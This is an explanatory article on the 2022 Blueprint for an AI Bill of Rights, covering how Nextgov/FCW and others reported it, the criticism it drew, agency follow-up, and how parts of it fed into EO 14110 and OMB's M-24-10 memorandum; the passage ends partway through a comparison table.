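# Nextgov/FCW coverage of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

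## The news outlet, the October 2022 document and its five principles

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on October 4, 2022. In it, OSTP set out five protections that people should have when software helps make important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a government benefit. No agency, company or court has to follow the paper itself, but other documents made parts of it binding on federal agencies in 2024. A new administration replaced those rules in 2025.

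Nextgov/FCW is a news outlet that covers technology in the US federal government. Its readers are the officials who buy and run that technology and the contractors who sell it. They mostly needed to know whether the Blueprint would require agencies to do anything differently.

### The outlet

Nextgov and FCW began as rivals. Nextgov concentrated on emerging technology, and FCW on procurement, policy and the business of federal IT. GovExec, which already published Nextgov, bought FCW in September 2021. In May 2023 the editors announced in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* (Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider, 2023) that the two would become one publication. By November 2024 GovExec had also merged the newsroom with Route Fifty's, and one team now covers technology in federal, state and local government (GovExec, 2024). The outlet still publishes as Nextgov/FCW, where *Tech policy coalition calls for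 new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) covered the aftermath of the midterm elections.

When the Blueprint came out in October 2022, Nextgov and FCW were separate titles with the same owner, so an article from that autumn belongs to one or the other. The name "Nextgov/FCW" applies only to what the outlet published from mid-2023 on, after the two merged.

### How the document came about

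The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) opens with a short account of what the office does. Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP also coordinates science policy between agencies and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review research spending. It can convene agencies and publish recommendations, but it cannot write a regulation, fine a company or order an agency to switch off a system. Agencies write regulations under statutes, and OMB is the White House office that issues memoranda directing how agencies run their own operations.

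The idea for the document first appeared in an October 2021 *Wired* essay by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson, its deputy director for science and society. They argued that Americans need a bill of rights for an AI-powered world. Announcing the effort, OSTP said the country should "clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect", a line quoted in *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. OSTP's early ideas for enforcement included using the government's own purchasing, putting conditions on its contractors or seeking new laws, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *The “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022). OSTP could do none of these alone, because the first two needed OMB and the agencies that buy, and the third needed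 Congress.

Over the following year, OSTP held panel discussions and public listening sessions, issued a formal request for information and opened an email address for comments. In their post for the launch, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer wrote that hundreds of people had contributed, from high school students and workers to software engineers and chief executives, and that nearly all of them wanted clear federal guidelines. OSTP also consulted more than 20 agencies, according to another law firm's note, DLA Piper's *White House AI Bill of Rights may prompt agency rulemaking and legislation* (2022).

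OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, at a White House event. The federal trade press treated it as news about agencies. Federal News Network's *White House AI ‘Bill of Rights’ sets higher bar for agencies* led with the administration raising the standard for how agencies both oversee and use AI. It quoted Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's new director, who said the White House had stepped in because no single agency or company could understand these tools from its own use of them. It also quoted Nelson, Chiraag Bains of the Domestic Policy Council, and the heads of several agencies with enforcement powers. The article reported that agencies should expect new procurement policy and guidance, so that the tools they bought would be transparent and free of bias.

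Any "higher bar" for agencies that day came from their own commitments, to which the white paper added no requirements. Federal News Network described the Bill of Rights as setting out what more than a dozen agencies would do, but the administration listed those commitments in a separate announcement the same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022). Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering*, presented them as a start on the Blueprint and "only a down payment". Federal News Network mentioned well down its article that the paper was nonbinding. The Associated Press reported in the second paragraph of a story carried by SecurityWeek that the Blueprint contained no specific enforcement actions and that officials meant it as a call to action.

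### Which systems it covers

Under OSTP's two-part test, the Blueprint applies to any system that is automated and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services.

The first part is very broad. An automated system is "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, help with decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise deal with people. The software doesn't have to be AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the document, said in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the definition was broad because the effects on people go beyond what anyone would call AI in October 2022, and the meaning of the term could change by November. OSTP gave a similar reason in the paper and added that fairly simple tools can do the same harm.

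The second part does the narrowing. OSTP listed three kinds of effect that count:

- effects on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including voting, free speech and freedom from unlawful surveillance
- effects on equal opportunity in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment
- effects on access to healthcare, financial services, social services, government benefits and the like

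A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits receives more claims than its staff can read, so it buys software that scores each claim by how likely it is to be ineligible. Claims with high scores get a denial letter, and the rest go forward for payment. Whether the software is a neural network or a twenty-line formula, it passes both parts of the test, because it uses computation to determine an outcome and the outcome is a government benefit. A spreadsheet that forecasts the agency's paper use passes only the first part.

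*White House Blueprint is the Starting Point for Building Responsible AI*, an outside commentary that Nextgov published in January 2023, made a more sweeping version of this argument. Steve Mills and Sean Singer of the Boston Consulting Group warned agencies with little data expertise against thinking that the Blueprint hardly concerned them. They argued that OSTP's definition of an automated system includes even basic statistical analysis, so every federal agency is probably using systems "subject to the blueprint". But they quoted only the definition and left out the second part of the test, without which the Blueprint would also cover the paper forecast. Their conclusion is probably right anyway, since every agency hires people and employment is on OSTP's list. The phrase "subject to" is odd, though, because the Blueprint isn't binding.

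### The five principles

Each principle starts with a promise to "you", the person affected by a system, followed by what the system's designers, developers and deployers should do to keep that promise. OSTP also attached a technical companion. MeriTalk, another federal technology outlet, described it as a handbook with examples of concrete steps for each principle.

**Safe and effective systems.** People should be protected from systems that are dangerous or do not work. OSTP asks for testing before deployment, work to identify and reduce risks, monitoring afterwards, and an independent evaluation that is made public whenever possible. MeriTalk highlighted the call to consult the public through all phases of development, rather than only inviting comments on a finished product. The benefits agency would talk to claimants and caseworkers while the software was still being designed. It would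 then run the software on several thousand old claims that staff had decided correctly, and count how many valid ones it rejected. If there were too many, the agency would have to be willing to drop the project, since OSTP says testing may lead to a system not being deployed or being removed. Monitoring is needed because a system that passed its first test can go wrong later. Nelson and colleagues had in mind, among other cases, older Americans who lost critical health benefits after a change to an algorithm.

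**Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Under OSTP's definition, algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. Steps to prevent it include using representative data, testing for disparities between groups before and after launch, and publishing the results in a plain-language impact assessment.

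Suppose the benefits software wrongly denies 4 in every 100 valid claims from men and 9 in every 100 from women, even though it was never given any claimant's sex. It may have learned to count gaps in a work history against claimants, and more women than men have such gaps because they stopped work to raise children. The gap then acts as a proxy for sex, so deleting the column marked "sex" would not solve the problem. This is why OSTP asks designers to guard against proxies. The word "unjustified" also matters, because a difference in overall denial rates might reflect a real difference in who qualifies, while a difference in how often the software rejects people who do qualify is much harder to defend.

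Under the **data privacy** principle, people should have built-in protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them. The most concrete step is to collect only the data strictly necessary for the context. The benefits agency could therefore collect medical evidence and earnings records, but not search claimants' social media to see whether they look ill.

OSTP would let consent justify collecting data only where people can give it "appropriately and meaningfully". Someone who needs the money for rent is in no position to refuse, so a ticked box on the claim form would do little to justify collecting their data. Where people cannot give such consent, OSTP asks for safeguards in the design of the system. It also wants tighter limits on data about health, work, education, criminal justice and finance, and no continuous surveillance in places where it is likely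 to restrict people's rights or opportunities.

**Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them. The deployer should provide plain-language documentation, name whoever is responsible for the system and give clear, timely explanations of individual outcomes. Under this standard, a letter denying a claim would state that software had scored the claim and give the actual reason, for example that a wage record for March showed earnings above the limit. The claimant could then reply that the wages belonged to someone else with the same name. Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, described a similar problem at the launch, saying that algorithms falsely attach criminal convictions to people every day because they share a common last name, Federal News Network reported.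 OSTP also wants explanations to be "technically valid", which would rule out a plausible reason that a clerk made up afterward.

**Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead, where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly consider and fix a problem. The document calls for a process for escalating errors and appeals, training for the staff who handle them, and a check that the process does not unreasonably burden the public. At the benefits agency, the claimant with the wrong wage record would reach a trained caseworker who could overrule the score, without waiting months for a hearing.

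This is probably the loosest of the five principles, because it depends so much on how "where appropriate" is interpreted. OSTP bases appropriateness on reasonable expectations in the context, broad access, and protection from especially harmful impacts. The agency could plausibly require everyone to go through the first automated screening, provided a person looked at the claim before the agency sent a denial. OSTP does ask for human consideration of adverse decisions in sensitive areas such as health and employment.

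The principles overlap on purpose, and OSTP calls them a set of backstops. In the example, testing before launch, the denial letter or an appeal could reveal the faulty wage record. The effort should also be in proportion to the possible harm, so software that can cut off someone's income needs far more than software that reorders a waiting list for parking permits.

### The legal disclaimer

In a page of legal text before the principles, OSTP wrote that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one. Neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with the principles.

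If the agency in the example never tested its software, the claimant could not sue it for ignoring the Blueprint, because the paper creates no legal right against the government or anyone else. It creates no defense either, and OSTP warns that adopting the five principles may not satisfy existing legal requirements. The claimant could still rely on existing law. OSTP points out that the Constitution and existing statutes, including civil rights law, already require some of the protections, while others would need new laws or policies.

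The disclaimer also allows exceptions. The principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, and in some circumstances they may not suit an agency's mission. Law enforcement may withhold or adjust notice to protect its sources and methods. For national security and defense, OSTP defers to agencies' existing policies and suggests only that the Blueprint can inform them "where feasible". Agencies remained subject to older obligations, including Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 on trustworthy AI in the federal government.

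According to the White House announcement, Nelson said on launch day that the practices "aren't just aspirational; they are achievable". In the paper itself, OSTP called the Blueprint "an exercise in envisioning a future". The Blueprint gave agency officials a list of good practices but no instruction to adopt them. Mills and Singer told Nextgov's readers that agency leaders would now have to find the money, train staff and set up governance for the teams that buy and build these systems. They had some evidence that this would be hard. In a global survey of more than 1,000 executives by Boston Consulting Group and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 61% of public-sector managers named a lack of funding and resources as a significant obstacle to responsible AI, and the view that such work is a box-checking exercise was 30% more common in public agencies than in private firms.

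## The first year: criticism and what agencies did

In the year after the launch, critics complained that the Blueprint had no force, that it clashed with the government's other main guidance on AI, and that it covered the wrong things. Each complaint had some merit, though some critics overstated what OSTP had written.

### No force

*Wired* called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech" in a headline that WRAL TechWire quoted in its story on the launch. The magazine argued that OSTP had aimed the paper mainly at the federal government and had no power over the large companies that build most of the technology.

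Venkatasubramanian answered this a week later in his Tech Policy Press interview. He said that OSTP makes neither laws nor regulations, and that its staff had to have lawyers present even to talk to regulators. He agreed that the paper was not enough and called it the start of a long process, but thought OSTP might never have published anything if it had held out for something binding. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution fellow who studies algorithms and policy, mostly defended the document in the same interview, but thought it was probably a mistake to call a long advisory paper a bill of rights because the name led people to expect more.

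A year later, in October 2023, Nextgov/FCW reported that 16 Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, wanted President Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies through his forthcoming executive order on AI. Its sister site Government Executive republished the article as *Democrats urge the White House to bind agencies* (2023). Federal chief information officer Clare Martorana had said in May that the government had over 1,100 uses of AI, and the outlet pointed out that agencies had little binding guidance on any of them. It also quoted Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Walsh had told the outlet earlier that GAO wasn't checking compliance because "there are no specific requirements. It's all aspirational."

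Walsh seems to have meant federal AI policy in general, not just the Blueprint, but his point applies to it. If a rule required the benefits agency to test its software before launch and publish the error rates, an auditor could ask for them, but an auditor cannot find an agency in breach of advice. GAO's December 2023 review confirmed that there was still no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. Meanwhile, reported AI uses at the 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

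OMB, not OSTP, had failed to write rules. Friedler and Selbst (2025) recount in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that Congress told OMB in a 2020 law to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB still hadn't done so in 2022, and Congress passed a second law that largely repeated the instruction.

In their October 11 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023), the Democrats proposed that an agency building an algorithm for its own use should have an independent assessor examine the algorithm's likely effects. An agency buying one would have had to make the vendor get such an assessment before the purchase. The same requirements would have applied to anyone who takes federal money, including state and local governments, and so would have covered many of the systems that decide on public benefits. The lawmakers mentioned cases in which algorithms had wrongly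 flagged claimants for fraud.

They were echoing more than 60 civil rights, labor and technology groups, which had written to Biden on September 5. The groups, led by the Center for American Progress (2023), wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days and carry them out within a year. They said that neither a mention of the Blueprint in OMB guidance nor an instruction to assess tools under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework would satisfy them.

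Venkatasubramanian told Nextgov/FCW by email that binding agencies was a "great idea" but would require detailed OMB guidance on what agencies had to do. An earlier binding order had achieved little without such detail. Executive Order 13960, from the last weeks of the first Trump administration, required civilian agencies to list their uses of AI. The council of agency chief information officers then asked only for the department, the name of each system and a description. Engler wrote in Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections* that almost every department supplied only that. Nobody reading the lists could tell where a system's data came from or whether people could opt out. An order telling agencies to follow five broad principles, with no further instructions, could easily have achieved as little.

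Biden signed his AI executive order, EO 14110, on October 30, 2023. Markey and Jayapal said the same day that he had heeded their call (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, 2023).

### Conflict with the NIST framework

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, was already working on its AI Risk Management Framework when OSTP published the Blueprint. Congress had ordered the framework in 2020, and NIST began work in July 2021 and published the final version on January 26, 2023. Like the Blueprint, the framework is voluntary.

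A week before NIST finished its framework, two Republican House committee chairs, Frank Lucas of Science and James Comer of Oversight, wrote to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. ExecutiveGov dates the letter to January 19. The chairs said that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework on "fundamental issues like defining AI" and on what makes an AI system trustworthy. They asked for answers to 17 questions by January 31, MeriTalk reported. Their staff had held a call with OSTP in December, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023).

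A committee spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told the federal technology outlet FedScoop that the definitions were the main concern. NIST defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. OSTP's "automated system" is broader and includes software that only collects data. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* misquoted OSTP's term as "autonomous systems", which makes it sound more like a competing definition of AI than it is.

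Prabhakar made this point in her reply, which FedScoop obtained and covered in August 2023 in *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She wrote that the documents were "not contradictory" because the Blueprint doesn't define AI. OSTP had deliberately left out a definition. Venkatasubramanian told Tech Policy Press that people call a simple statistical model AI when they want to sell it, and something else when they would rather not discuss it.

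Prabhakar was right about the definitions. A camera that only records license plates outside a public housing block makes no prediction, so it is probably not an AI system under NIST's definition, but it could be an automated system under OSTP's. An official using both documents would still have to work out what each one covered, and Vaughan worried that competing guidance would "muddy the waters" for the people trying to apply it.

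Nicole Foster, an AI policy director at Amazon Web Services, told FedScoop that the Blueprint and the NIST framework were inconsistent, but that she wasn't sure this had massive implications while both were voluntary. If legal duties or liability were at stake, she said, "the definition really matters". In 2023, different groups of Democrats pushed to make each document binding on agencies. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens urged OMB to require agencies to follow the NIST framework, as Akin Gump's *House Democrats Call for Federal Agencies’ Adoption of NIST Framework* (2023) notes. In October, Markey and Jayapal's group asked for the Blueprint to be made binding.

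Lucas and Comer also complained that OSTP's year of collecting input was much less rigorous than NIST's process, which had included workshops and several drafts published for comment. Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, replied that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint and that OSTP had given NIST extensive comments in return. She called the two "complementary frameworks", with the Blueprint covering one category of risk, threats to people's rights. Her reply shows that the two offices had talked to each other, but it doesn't answer the complaint about public drafts. Critics of OSTP's process were also right that its one formal request for information was about biometrics, such as facial recognition, rather than AI in general.

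Lucas was not persuaded. He told FedScoop in August that any discrepancy between the framework and other White House documents could confuse industry.

### Law enforcement and business

Some critics thought OSTP had asked too little of the police. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the blueprint's greatest limitation. Engler wrote that the nonbinding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement", and noted that nobody from law enforcement had spoken at the launch.

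Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described a problem with police use of facial recognition at a December 2022 panel that Brookings published as *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Police run a photograph through the software, get a match, and put the matched person's picture in a photo lineup, where a witness picks it out. At trial the prosecution relies on the witness and never mentions the software, so the defense gets no hearing on whether the software was reliable. Notice and explanation would be especially valuable to that defendant, but OSTP said police might need to adjust or withhold notice.

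OSTP argued that law enforcement might need to protect people's rights by other means. Harlan Yu, who runs the technology and justice nonprofit Upturn, said on the panel that the disclaimer troubled him but that he thought politics had required it. Greco suspected that police would have been hard to persuade anyway, but he feared that an explicit exemption would embolden them.

"Exemption" is a little too strong, because the disclaimer left the police no freer to ignore the principles than the benefits agency was. One of OSTP's examples of harm was a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighborhoods they already patrolled, because it had learned from records of their earlier arrests. But OSTP could only persuade, and it lost much of its influence over police by telling them they might be a special case. Both 2023 letters asked Biden to correct this. The advocacy groups wanted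 no exemption for law enforcement or national security, and the Democrats wanted the principles to apply "wherever possible".

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, thought OSTP had asked for too much. Its launch-day statement, which WRAL TechWire printed, warned that some recommendations "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". The Blueprint was not binding, so this could happen only if policymakers turned the recommendations into rules. The Chamber wanted voluntary frameworks like NIST's instead.

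The Chamber's main example was the definition of an automated system, which it said was so broad that basic computing could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. Like Mills and Singer in Nextgov, the Chamber overlooked the second part of OSTP's test, which concerned a system's effects on people. OSTP had also excluded web hosting, data storage and other "passive computing infrastructure" by name.

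The Chamber had a better argument about audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022) objected to giving outside evaluators, including journalists, unfiltered access to systems when there were no agreed standards for auditing AI. Two auditors could test the same benefits software in different ways and disagree about whether it was fair. Prabhakar's letter to Congress partly answered this by pointing out that the Blueprint allows measures to protect trade secrets. Sorelle Friedler, a former Google engineer who helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, told the Brookings panel that testing and monitoring were already standard practice in the software industry. She thought companies could gain a competitive advantage from AI that people trust. Neither side estimated what the practices would cost.

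### What agencies promised on launch day

Yu told the same panel that people would judge the Blueprint by what agencies did next. He picked out two promises to watch, from the Department of Education and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Both came from the White House announcement on launch day, which mixed new commitments with work agencies had already finished. For example, the guidance it listed on hiring algorithms and disability dated from May 2022.

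The Department of Education was due to publish recommendations on AI in teaching and learning by early 2023. It published them a little late, in May, according to *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024). Its recommendations included keeping humans involved in decisions, protecting students' data and reducing bias. Engler had said in his assessment that Education seemed behind other departments, and he told the panel that the department's staff working on these issues could be counted on one hand.

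HUD promised guidance on tenant-screening algorithms that might violate the Fair Housing Act, but it set no deadline. Yu gave the example of a tenant who falls behind on rent during the pandemic, faces an eviction filing, and then pays in full. A data broker may keep selling the record of that filing to landlords, who keep rejecting the tenant. Lage and colleagues mention no such guidance in their review of the first year, and they found little sign that HUD was working on algorithmic bias.

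The record on health is less clear. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised a review of the evidence on health care algorithms and racial disparities, and a plan for designing health equity into technology, both by the end of 2022. Lage and colleagues don't report whether either came out on time. They describe staff briefings and training on AI, but these continued HHS's January 2021 AI strategy and its playbook on trustworthy AI from that September. HHS had also proposed its rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms before the Blueprint's launch.

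The administration had also promised new policies for using and buying AI across the government, the commitment that mattered most to Nextgov/FCW's readers. GAO's December 2023 finding means that the promise was still unfulfilled after 14 months.

Engler had expected uneven results. His assessment was more a forecast than a review of what agencies had done, because it first ran in *Lawfare* in the week of the launch. Brookings reposted it on November 21, 2022. He thought critics who called the Blueprint toothless were missing the point, because any real enforcement would come from agencies acting under their own laws. He listed substantial work on credit, hiring, health care and property valuation, and argued that agencies make better policy on problems they have chosen themselves. A team working on unfair home appraisals, for instance, can deal with the human appraisers as well as the software.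 But if an agency doesn't want to act, he said on the panel, "you get nothing". He saw almost nothing on law enforcement, little on the surveillance of workers, and no mention of the algorithms that set what many students pay for college. He wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies and put pressure on the reluctant ones, but he found no clear plan for that in the Blueprint.

### Whether agencies followed the Blueprint

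Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University, tried to measure the Blueprint's influence. Beginning in October 2023, they searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work that matched its principles.

Only five departments had mentioned the Blueprint by name in any public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done work after October 2022 that fit at least one of its principles. For example, the Justice Department issued a statement with three other agencies in April 2023 on enforcing the law against discrimination by automated systems. The Labor Department's disability office helped host a four-hour online meeting on AI in hiring.

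But much of this work had started earlier or had another cause. The Defense Department had announced in 2018 that it would write AI principles, and Homeland Security published an AI strategy in December 2020. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI two months after the Blueprint came out, but explicitly to comply with Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues also suspected that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had done more than the Blueprint to prompt departments to act. They concluded that the Blueprint's impact across the departments was "limited to non-existent".

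They count 12 of the 15 departments as active, which leaves three inactive, but they name only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, and later call Transportation the "lone laggard". The third may be HUD, where they found little, but they don't say so.

The bigger difficulty is that public records can't show why an agency did something. Suppose an official at the benefits agency reads the Blueprint and decides to test the software on old claims before launch. The official's memo requesting money for the test cites Executive Order 13960, because that order is binding and the Blueprint isn't. A search for mentions of the Blueprint would miss this test, even though the Blueprint prompted it. The same search would count a press release in which another agency praised the Blueprint while describing a project it had planned since 2021.

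The results show signs of this problem. Education and HHS are not among the five departments that named the Blueprint, although the White House had announced their work as advancing it, and Lage and colleagues describe HHS as adhering to it after October 2022. Timing is also an imperfect guide, because Venkatasubramanian told Tech Policy Press that OSTP tried out its ideas on agencies while it was still drafting. Some agency work from early 2022 could therefore reflect the Blueprint before its publication, though this can't explain what Defense did in 2018. Lage and colleagues acknowledged that a proper answer would need extensive interviews with officials and a search that also covered independent agencies. Several of the regulators at the launch, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, are independent.

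A count of departments would also leave out any influence on OMB, which is part of the White House. Friedler and Selbst argue that the Blueprint mattered most at OMB and that it "fed directly into" M-24-10, OMB's binding March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Friedler worked on both documents, so she knows how one led to the other but also has a stake in the claim. She and Selbst support it by comparing the wording of the two texts, which anyone can check.

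## How parts of the Blueprint became binding on agencies, 2023 to 2024

In EO 14110, issued between the Blueprint and M-24-10, President Biden told OMB to make agencies follow practices taken from the Blueprint. That instruction is the best evidence that the Blueprint shaped M-24-10, stronger than any similarity in their wording.

### The executive order

Prabhakar previewed the order before Biden signed it, in an online talk for a technology trade group on September 28, 2023. Washington Technology, a sister site that carries some of Nextgov/FCW's reporting, covered the talk in *White House to issue 'broad' executive order addressing AI risks and standards* (2023). In that article, Prabhakar said the administration was trying to understand how AI works in particular applications. She told MeriTalk and other listeners that the order aimed both to gain the benefits of AI and to manage its risks.

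Nextgov/FCW also reported a talk in which Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, called the order "a bridge to regulation" that went as far as existing law allowed. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but only Congress can give them new ones. IAPP's *White House preps a bridge to AI regulation* quoted Neuberger's remarks.

Biden signed the order on October 30. It was very long, with more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The Blueprint comes up in section 10.1(b)(iv) of the White House text. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance with minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. "Where appropriate", OMB was to include six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST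 framework:

- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring and evaluating AI continuously after deployment
- offering human consideration and remedies after adverse decisions

Lucas and Comer had complained that the Blueprint and the NIST framework conflicted. Biden drew on both and left OMB to reconcile them.

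The list covers perhaps two-thirds of the Blueprint. Biden omitted the right to opt out, the right to an explanation and nearly all of the data privacy principle. Elsewhere in the order, he told OMB to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers and to ask the public how to improve privacy assessments, but he set no limit there on what an agency could collect for an AI system.

### Why agencies had to comply

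OSTP could only advise agencies, but the president can direct them, including by executive order. OMB then turns the president's general instructions into detailed ones.

Congress had also given OMB authority of its own. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to comments on the draft, cited the 2020 and 2022 laws on government AI and OMB's older power over federal information technology in reply to a member of the public who doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI. The statutes also let OMB cover independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in M-24-10, although Biden's order had left them out of its definition of an agency.

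The memorandum placed no duties on private companies. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, wrote that it governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public (Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). A bank could ignore it, and so could a company selling software to the benefits agency, although the agency might then have to stop using a product it couldn't test. OMB dealt with contracts in a separate memorandum in September 2024. EO 14110 did directly require some AI developers to report to the government, but under a different law, the Defense Production Act.

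OMB also didn't bind state and local governments that take federal money, although Markey and Jayapal's group had wanted it to. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when choosing criteria for financial assistance. A state office could therefore use federal funding to run the same claims software as the federal benefits agency and have no duty under M-24-10 to test it.

The claimant with the wrong wage record still couldn't sue over a breach of the memorandum, but GAO's auditors now had the specific requirements that Walsh had said were missing.

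### From the draft to the final memorandum

OMB published draft guidance for agencies on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Nextgov/FCW interviewed Jason Miller, OMB's deputy director for management, and its sister site Washington Technology carried the article as *On the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023). The article focused on what agencies would have to do, such as appointing chief AI officers and arranging independent evaluations.

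The Blueprint appeared well down the article, where Miller said the draft was "fully consistent" with the Blueprint and the NIST framework and "translates them and prioritizes them in actionable ways for agencies". Miller, a senior official at OMB, was confirming the connection at the time, and by saying "prioritizes" he admitted that OMB had not taken everything. He also said the government had over 700 current AI uses. Martorana had said over 1,100 in May, which suggests that officials had no settled count of the systems they were about to regulate.

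OMB received 208 comments. Many people thought the proposed deadline of August 1, 2024, was too soon, and OMB moved it to December 1. Young issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed. Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters the memorandum was binding, according to FedManager's *Sweeping New AI Rules for Federal Agencies*.

### Which uses of AI it covered

OMB applied the strictest rules to two categories of AI. One was rights-impacting AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or entity. OMB grouped these effects under three headings: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities; and access to critical government resources or services. The Blueprint lists the same three kinds of effect in the same order, which supports Friedler and Selbst's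 claim about the wording.

Safety-impacting AI takes actions, or is a principal basis for decisions, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. One of OMB's examples is software that controls a dam's safety functions. Some uses, including medical diagnosis, fall into both categories.

OMB also listed uses that it presumed to be in one category or the other. The rights list included deciding who is eligible for critical government services, so the benefits agency's software would be presumed rights-impacting. The list also covered federal law enforcement uses, including facial recognition, crime forecasting and tracking vehicles by license plate. OMB was considerably firmer with federal police than OSTP had been.

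But OMB covered less software than OSTP had. M-24-10 applied only to AI, and OMB excluded systems that follow only rules written by people. For example, the memorandum would not cover a formula written by the benefits agency's staff that added ten points for each missing document, even if it rejected many valid claims. The same formula would be covered if a computer had worked out the points from old claims, because OMB said no system was too simple to count as AI.

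Some commenters asked OMB to include automated decision systems by name. OMB refused because these systems don't always use AI and because it wanted to keep the definition in the 2020 law. That is a reasonable legal argument, but losing rent money harms a claimant just as much whether the formula behind the decision came from AI or a person.

### What agencies had to do

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories. Before using the AI, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. The other six practices applied while the system was running and included monitoring, a human review at least once a year, staff training and a plain-language public description.

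OMB required six more practices for rights-impacting AI. Before using it, an agency had to check for discrimination and consult affected communities. Afterward, the agency had to keep monitoring for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions, give them a way to contest the result and let them opt out. OMB qualified several of these requirements with phrases such as "where practicable".

An agency that hadn't applied the practices by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the AI until it complied, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year for a use that couldn't feasibly meet the deadline. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

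Every agency had 60 days to appoint this officer, who could be an existing official with the right expertise. The officer could not delegate decisions on waivers. Most agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. From 2024, they had to identify which uses affected rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. This was much more than most departments had reported under the 2020 order.

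M-24-10 did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses individually, but it still had to follow the practices for AI outside national security systems.

The table matches the Blueprint's principles with these rules.

| Blueprint principle | Counterpart in M-24-10 | Narrowed or left out |
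|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review, monitoring, public consultation | The reviewer can work for the agency and need not publish the review; consultation is only for rights-impacting AI |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Testing for disparities, mitigation, and an end to use if the agency can't fix unlawful discrimination | Rights-impacting AI only; no duty to publish the full assessment |
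| Data privacy | Records of where data came from and whether it suits the purpose | No new rules on consent, limiting collection or continuous surveillance |
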